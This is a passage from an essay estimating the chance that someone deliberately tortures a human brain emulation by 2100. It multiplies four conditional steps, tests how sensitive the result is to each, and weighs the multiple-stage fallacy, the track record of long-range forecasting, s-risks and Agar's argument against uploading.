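Protections also have to keep improving, or at least keep working. A comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* notes that one model of existential risk gives an optimistic result only if safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough. The risk to emulations may not fall that way, because the people trying to steal and hide them will also have better technology.

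An institution that reduces the hazard to zero isn't enough if it can fail. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year. It would last 1,000 years on average, and few human governments have lasted that long. If nobody rebuilds it and the old hazard of 0.1% a year returns, the event is still almost certain within 10,000 years.

Digital institutions might last much longer. *Weak point in most important century lock in* argues that a mostly digital society could stay stable for billions of years, because whoever wanted stability could keep several copies of anything important and use them to undo any change. If such a society inspected every computer and banned deliberate cruelty to emulated minds, the hazard could fall to almost nothing and stay there. But the same methods could keep a cruel regime in power, and inspecting every computer would require enormous surveillance. The long-run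 probability would then be either very high or fairly low, depending on who held power when the stability began.

### What could keep it up

Independent jurisdictions make it hard to reduce the hazard everywhere. If every country but one eliminates it, and the hazard in the last stays at 0.1%, the event still becomes almost certain in the long run. The number of jurisdictions could also grow, particularly if people settle space. If that number doubles every 50 years while the hazard in each one halves, the total hazard doesn't fall.

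Cheap hardware is a problem because it lets people act in private. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* reports a common response, that people can already torture animals in secret fairly easily. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because animal cruelty continues even though it is illegal in many countries and most people condemn it. A cruel person needs only an animal and somewhere private. Once an emulation can run on a household computer, laws might make abuse rare but not keep reducing it.

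Permanent copies could preserve the danger even after security improves. Eubanks considers someone who stores data on hard drives that each have an even chance of failing every year. This person adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail, as long as at least one survives. Eubanks calculates that the data would have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. Someone with a stolen emulation could use the same method, so a single theft in the 2090s might provide sadists with victims thousands of years later.

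Eubanks' calculation assumes that the drives fail independently. If there is any constant yearly chance that a single event destroys them all, the data won't last forever. A police operation against a whole network of collectors could be such an event, but only if it found every copy.

### The long-run chance

Removing the deadline should raise P(R), but not to 100%. The figure of 0.1% a year made the arithmetic easy, and the real hazard could start much higher. If it stayed at 1.4% a year, the chance of the event would be about even within 50 years and would approach 100% over all time. If it started at 1.4% and halved every 50 years, the total for all time would be about 64%.

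A forecaster who can't tell which of these futures is more likely could average the two and get about 82%. A defensible range for P(R given B, S and W) with no deadline is 60% to 95%, with a central estimate of about 80%. An estimate above 95% would require confidence that nobody will ever reduce the hazard quickly and that civilisation will last long enough for the remaining risk to add up.

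## What probability do the steps give together?

With the 2100 deadline back in place, the central estimates are 40% for a working human emulation (B), 70% for its ability to suffer (S), 99% for someone wanting it to suffer for a long time (W), and 30% for that person getting a copy and using it (R). Their product is

0.40 × 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.083

Together, the steps give about an 8% chance that by the end of 2100 somebody will deliberately make an emulation suffer for at least a subjective lifetime. Other inputs give very different answers.

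| Inputs | B | S | W | R | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10% | 50% | 90% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Low end of each range | 20% | 50% | 95% | 10% | 1% |
| Central | 40% | 70% | 99% | 30% | 8% |
| High end of each range | 60% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 24% |
| Very high | 70% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The first and last rows illustrate more extreme views, and the evidence doesn't support either well. A 10% chance of emulation is below every forecast that gives a figure for 2100. An R of 80% would require a more than 90% chance that someone succeeds, even if misuse became practical only five years after the first emulation.

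### Which step matters most

The next table moves one input at a time across its range and keeps the others at their central values.

| Step | Range | Product |
|---|---|---|
| B | 20–60% | 4.2–12.5% |
| S | 50–80% | 5.9–9.5% |
| W | 95–100% | 8.0–8.4% |
| R | 10–50% | 2.8–13.9% |

R matters most, because its high end is five times its low end. B comes second, with a threefold range. Whether laboratories can keep emulations secure could change the forecast severalfold, while using 99% instead of 95% for W would barely change it.

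Unlike the other steps, S (whether emulations can suffer) is mostly a question about what consciousness is, not about what people will do. The central estimate for the event is about 12% if emulations can suffer and zero if they can't. The 8% is a weighted average of the two, so it no longer applies for someone who becomes convinced of either answer.

The 1% and the 24% also require all four inputs to be at the same end of their ranges. That would be unlikely if the inputs were independent, but B and R probably tend to be high or low together, which makes both figures less unlikely.

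### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would need to pass and thought he had at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's reasoning he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%.

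Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this estimate as its main example of a general mistake, which is to list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability and multiply them to get a small number. People can get a small number this way for almost any outcome, including ones that later happen. Arbital allows that 2% may have been reasonable in August, since Trump's success surprised many people. The more likely error was the 50% for each of the later stages. A candidate who has got through the first four is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the fifth should be higher.

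A forecaster could make the same mistake with emulations by counting obstacles in R that belong in B. Suppose she puts R at 5% because a human emulation would need thousands of today's best chips and nobody knows how to turn a brain scan into a working model. That lowers the forecast to 1.4%. But R applies only to futures in which somebody has already built a human emulation. In those futures, the scan problem has been solved, and the number of chips needed may no longer be an obstacle either.

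Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose post made the fallacy well known, called Jeff Kaufman's much-discussed estimate of the chances of cryonics an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of it. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that running him as a simulation would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would very probably have cheap, powerful computers. He also wanted cryonics to work and wasn't looking for reasons to dismiss it. He had decided beforehand how high the probability must be for him to sign up.

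Kaufman accepts that it is hard to imagine a surprising future and then fully adjust to it, so he takes predictions of this kind less seriously. He still thinks the method is better than guessing the total directly. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and he says it works fairly well. That example helps his case only a little, because a business can check its estimates against thousands of customers, while nobody has any emulations to check an estimate of R against.

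Conditional probabilities may not solve the whole problem. A forum post, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), claims that the method gives systematically low answers even when people use them. One likely reason is that people avoid figures near 0% or 100%, so every extra stage pulls the product down. Suppose a forecaster divides R into six stages:

1. somebody offers a copy;
2. the buyer finds the seller;
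3. he gets enough hardware;
4. he removes any built-in protection;
5. he escapes detection;
6. he keeps the machine running for the whole lifetime.

If she gives each stage 70%, R is 12% and the whole forecast is about 3%. At 82% each, R is 30% and the forecast is back at 8%. Few people could say which figure is better for any of these stages. Using four broad steps limits this error, but it also hides some of the guesswork inside R.

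### Missing routes and vivid stories

Silver's sixth stage was a fight he expected at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid it. A forecast is too low if it treats one possible route to an outcome as the only route.

Nobody can skip any of the four steps in this forecast, because they follow from the definition of the event. There are several routes *within* R, though. To use invented figures, suppose that the chance of misuse by 2100 is 15% through theft, 10% through a government's own emulation programme, 5% through an employee with access, and 5% through a company or collector who owns the emulation legally. If the four routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

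1 − (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 31%

A forecaster who considers only thieves would halve her estimate. The true total would be somewhat below 31%, because strict control of large computers would make all four routes harder at once.

A list of routes can also mislead, by making the outcome look too likely. Someone who wants a frightening answer can keep inventing routes, just as someone who wants a reassuring one can keep inventing stages. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one leads to the outcome.

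The conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a more general one that includes it, also pushes estimates up. The opening case has a bankrupt cryonics company, a private buyer, a frozen brain and a century of distress. Each detail makes the story less probable because it rules out other ways for the event to happen. But the story may seem more probable than "someone, somewhere, makes an emulation suffer" because it is easier to picture. If one in twenty qualifying cases involved a bankrupt cryonics company, the central estimate of 8% would fall to about 0.4% for cases of that kind.

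As Arbital points out, people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may find a long list of stages especially persuasive. They have learned to distrust stories with many parts, so they may take a tiny product for the result of careful thought even when it is too low.

### When one cause affects several steps

Very fast technical progress could bring the first emulation earlier, make emulations cheap soon afterwards, and leave legislators and security engineers too little time to prepare. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the chances in each case are those given below. These figures are all invented, but chosen so that their averages match the central estimates.

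| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation by 2100 | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Misuse becomes affordable with enough time left | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Someone gets a copy and nobody stops him | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| All three | 33.6% | 1.6% | 17.6% |

The correct figure is 17.6%, the average of the bottom row. Multiplying the three averages gives only 12%, because nearly all futures with emulations have fast progress, and the other two chances are also higher in those futures. After multiplying by S and W, the correct figure is 12.2%, rather than the earlier 8.3%.

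The central estimate needs only part of that correction, because its 60% already covers only futures in which an emulation arrives by 2100. The 50% was a single judgement for all futures. If only the 50% needs adjusting, the example raises the forecast to about 10%.

Fast progress might not help the people who want to misuse emulations. The AI systems that speed up neuroscience might also find security flaws before thieves do, or help police detect suspicious computing. If the third row were 40% with fast progress and 60% with slow progress, the total would be 8.6%, almost the same as the simple product.

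Some causes also make one step more likely and another less likely. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, the first emulation may be cheap from the start but arrive late, which leaves less time before the deadline. Connections between the steps therefore don't always raise the combined probability. Fast progress probably does raise it on balance, because security and law usually lag behind new technology.

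### How accurate are forecasts this long?

Several inputs rest on the opinions of a few dozen people who chose to answer a question online or reply to an invitation. These people are unlikely to find out whether they were right. Forecasters on the main Metaculus question about emulation put a quarter of the probability on dates after 2207.

Long-range forecasts on other subjects offer only a little evidence. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for large studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964, for example, was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but "wide access" could mean access by thousands of people or by billions. Forecasters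 rarely stated how confident they were, and often had little incentive to be accurate. Researchers usually had no simple forecasting method to compare the forecasts with, so a good score might only mean that the questions were easy.

Most forecasts of emulation come with probabilities, which avoids one of these problems, but they still have the others. Some of the neuroscientists complained that the word "emulation" was unclear, and nobody will lose money or reputation if a survey answer about 2125 is wrong.

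The studies that do exist disagree. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions, made in publications of the 1990s and a 1991 novel, about military technology in 2020. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as "quite high". But they left out predictions that were too vague to grade, counted a technology as available if any developed country had successfully tested a working system, and rewrote predictions of the form "this is possible if research succeeds" as plain statements that it would happen. These choices are reasonable for an army planning its research, but the resulting accuracy doesn't show that the original writers knew how likely their predictions were to come true.

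Other results that Kott and Perconti review are less encouraging. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the predicted waiting time. By that standard, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of longer ones. Measured from 2025, the Metaculus median of 2073 would count as correct if the first emulation arrived between about 2059 and 2087. The 14% doesn't apply directly, because the forecasters spread their probability over centuries instead of predicting one date, but it is a good reason not to treat the median as a likely date.

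The accuracy of forecasts also depends on the field. Albright checked technology forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Emulation needs progress in computing, where the record is best, but also in microscopy, tissue preparation and neuroscience. Forecasts of when hardware will be powerful enough may therefore be more reliable than forecasts of when researchers will work out how neurons behave.

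### Twenty-five years of evidence

The closest thing to a proper test of long-range probabilities comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 and then 34 people for the chances of various events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers after 2022. They used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

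(f − x)²

where f is the probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Specialists did better than other well-educated forecasters at predicting which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons (they averaged 0.034 against 0.057, where lower is better). They did no better at predicting which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation (0.097 against 0.092). Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

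So expertise can help with 25-year forecasts, at least on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues warn against concluding much more than that. They chose slow-moving subjects, in a fairly calm period, to give forecasters a chance. Their scale also had no answer between 0% and 10%, and 65% of answers were zero. Many of the disagreements about emulations are about probabilities in that range.

They found that averages of many forecasts beat most individual forecasters, especially over 25 years, which is a reason to trust a group's average more than one person's guess. They also found that people who saw a risk of at least 10% in the first five years usually raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The risk R also builds up over years and across many emulations, so a quick intuitive estimate of it may be too low.

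The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within 25 years. The average estimate was 11% among specialists in nuclear proliferation and 18% among the rest. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. A single forecast of 11% gets a Brier score of 0.01, and one of 18% gets 0.03. But one outcome can't show which group judged the risk correctly. If an attack had happened, the scores would have been 0.79 and 0.67, and the specialists would have done worse.

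The same will be true of emulations. If 2100 ends without a case, a forecast of 1% will score better than one of 24%, even if the world was very lucky. A case might also happen and never become public. Suppose the true chance is 8.3% and people discover 40% of such cases (an invented figure). The chance of a discovered case is then only 3.3%. A prediction market that paid out on discovered cases should trade near 3%, because traders would have no reason to account for hidden ones.

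*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, an article on the early results of a forecasting tournament, says the long-range answers seem more like opinion polls than predictions. That description fits the forecasts of emulation fairly well. They show what a few interested people believed when asked. Some of those people know a great deal about brains or forecasting, but no one knows how often people like them are right about events like this.

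### Estimates for s-risks in general

Sotala and Gloor argue that the probability of s-risks is comparable to that of human extinction, but 80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks are much less likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts developments in AI, has informally estimated the probability of a much more specific accident, in which developers correctly describe human values to an AI system but an error makes it pursue the opposite. His estimate is about 1 in 30,000, uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

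Even if these estimates agreed, they couldn't replace an estimate for this event, because s-risks involve far more suffering. In the mildest of the three categories that Sotala and Gloor describe, a small fraction of an enormous population suffers, but their total suffering is many times that of everyone in Earth's history. More than 100 billion people have lived so far, and a million emulated victims would be about 0.001% of that number. If each victim suffered for an ordinary lifetime, the total would fall far short of an s-risk.

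An s-risk could also occur without any human emulations, so the s-risk estimate isn't this forecast with a higher threshold for scale. The two events overlap only where someone deliberately torments human emulations on an enormous scale.

Because of that overlap, torment on that scale before 2100 can't be more likely than torment of at least one emulation by then. Someone who gives the larger event a probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore can't give the smaller event a lower one. This limit barely narrows the estimate for the smaller event, since 1%, 8% and 50% are all consistent with it.

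### Agar's argument against uploading

A person deciding whether to have her mind uploaded can't just wait for a better forecast, because she may die first. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that she should refuse, without settling whether uploading really transfers a person into a computer. He argues that there will always be some risk that it fails, and that this risk alone makes uploading irrational for anyone who cares about her own interests.

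He calls the argument "Searle's wager", and a LessWrong post on *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* describes it as a variant of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because of what they stand to gain or lose, even if they can't prove that God exists. In Agar's version, as *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) explains, the crucial premise is that the expected payoff of uploading is lower than that of not uploading. If p is the chance of failure, U the value of a successful upload and N the value of staying biological, and if failure is worth nothing, uploading is better only when

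(1 − p) × U > N

Suppose, using made-up values, that N is 100 and U is 110. Uploading is then worthwhile only if p, the risk of failure, is below about 9%. If U is 1,000 instead, because the alternative is a short life and an upload could live for centuries, uploading is worthwhile if p is anything below 90%. The argument therefore depends at least as much on how much better life as an upload would be as on whether there is some risk.

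Agar was writing about the danger that uploading fails. The second danger, torture, came up in a LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, which reports a point by the writer Gwern that a sadist could make millions of copies of an upload and torture them for ages. The worst outcome then has a negative value instead of zero. If U is 110, N is 100, uploading never fails, and prolonged torture counts as minus one million, a torture risk above about 1 in 100,000 makes uploading a bad choice.

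A reader of the argument thought that this risk couldn't be estimated. She could reasonably guess her chance of being kidnapped and tortured as a human, because there is information about how often that happens. There is much less information about emulations, and she doubted that this would change, because she didn't expect anyone to be able to monitor computers closely enough.

Another reader asked what estimate people should use if they can't make a reasonable one. On this reader's view, people still need a probability when evidence is lacking, but it should depend more on a starting assumption. The reader treated good and bad outcomes as equally likely and said that even a free, guaranteed upload wouldn't be attractive.

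The second reader is right that deciding whether to upload requires some judgement about the risk, since even someone who uploads without estimating it is acting as though it is low enough to accept. But calling the outcomes "good" and "bad" doesn't make them equally likely. Many outcomes lie between bliss and torture, and dividing them differently would give a different starting probability.

She shouldn't use the 8% from the four steps either, since it is the chance that *somebody* becomes a victim, and her own risk could be far smaller.

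### Should anyone give a number?

Some people doubt that probabilities apply to one-off events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this doubt to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. They also give the usual reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it looks unique depends on what a forecaster compares it with. Nobody has tortured an emulation, but people have stolen valuable files, evaded bans and abused captives, and a forecaster can compare the steps with those cases.

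The reply is sound, but the forecaster still has to choose a comparison. Some comparisons, such as human cloning and illegal images, suggest opposite answers. The evidence about cost and secrecy helps her choose, but it doesn't show conclusively which comparison is right.

A single figure helps people compare this danger with others and decide how much to spend on preventing it. It also opens the reasoning to criticism, because anyone who thinks 8% is too high has to say which input is wrong. The main drawback is that a figure like 8.3% looks more exact than it is, and people may remember it after they have forgotten the assumptions.

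A range shows more of the uncertainty than a single number does. A reader in the exchange about uploading compared a coin that is almost certainly fair with an election in a country where he knew only the candidates' names. He might answer 50% to both, but one conversation with somebody from that country could change his estimate for the election. The estimate for emulations is much more like the one for the election. But the range of 1% to 24% isn't a statistical margin of error, and the truth could lie outside it. Somebody who must decide today also has to know how much weight to give each end.

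Sarma and colleagues propose a more practical alternative in their report on general AI, which is for planners to use forecasts to organise scenarios, not as exact figures to plan around. Planners could then prepare both for emulations that need a warehouse of chips and for emulations that run on a desktop computer, without first agreeing on how likely each is. This works well for precautions that impose little on people, such as a law against tormenting emulations. It helps less in deciding whether to inspect private computers permanently, because people would reasonably want to know whether the danger is nearer 1% or 24% before accepting so much surveillance.

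The most sceptical position is that we are unaware of too many possibilities for any figure or range to mean much. Suppose someone in 1926 had tried to estimate how widely people would share illegal images a century later. She couldn't have listed the main ways they would be shared, because she had never heard of digital files or the internet. Forecasters today may be equally unaware of whatever will determine how people treat emulations in 2090. We also have no reason to assume that the unknown dangers and the unknown protections cancel out.

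This objection is strongest against R, which depends on institutions and technologies that don't exist yet. It has little force against W, because unknown motives could only raise a figure that is already close to 100%. It also doesn't justify ignoring what is known. Even a forecaster who refuses to give numbers should worry more if a laboratory emulates a mouse next year with a program that runs on a laptop, and less if mouse emulations turn out to need a model of every protein.

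The product is reliable enough for comparing large differences in probability, but not small ones. A change in the estimate from 8% to 10% is too small to justify changing a decision. Someone who thinks the chance is below 0.1% disagrees with the central estimate by a factor of more than eighty, and would have to explain which of the four steps is so much less likely than the evidence suggests.
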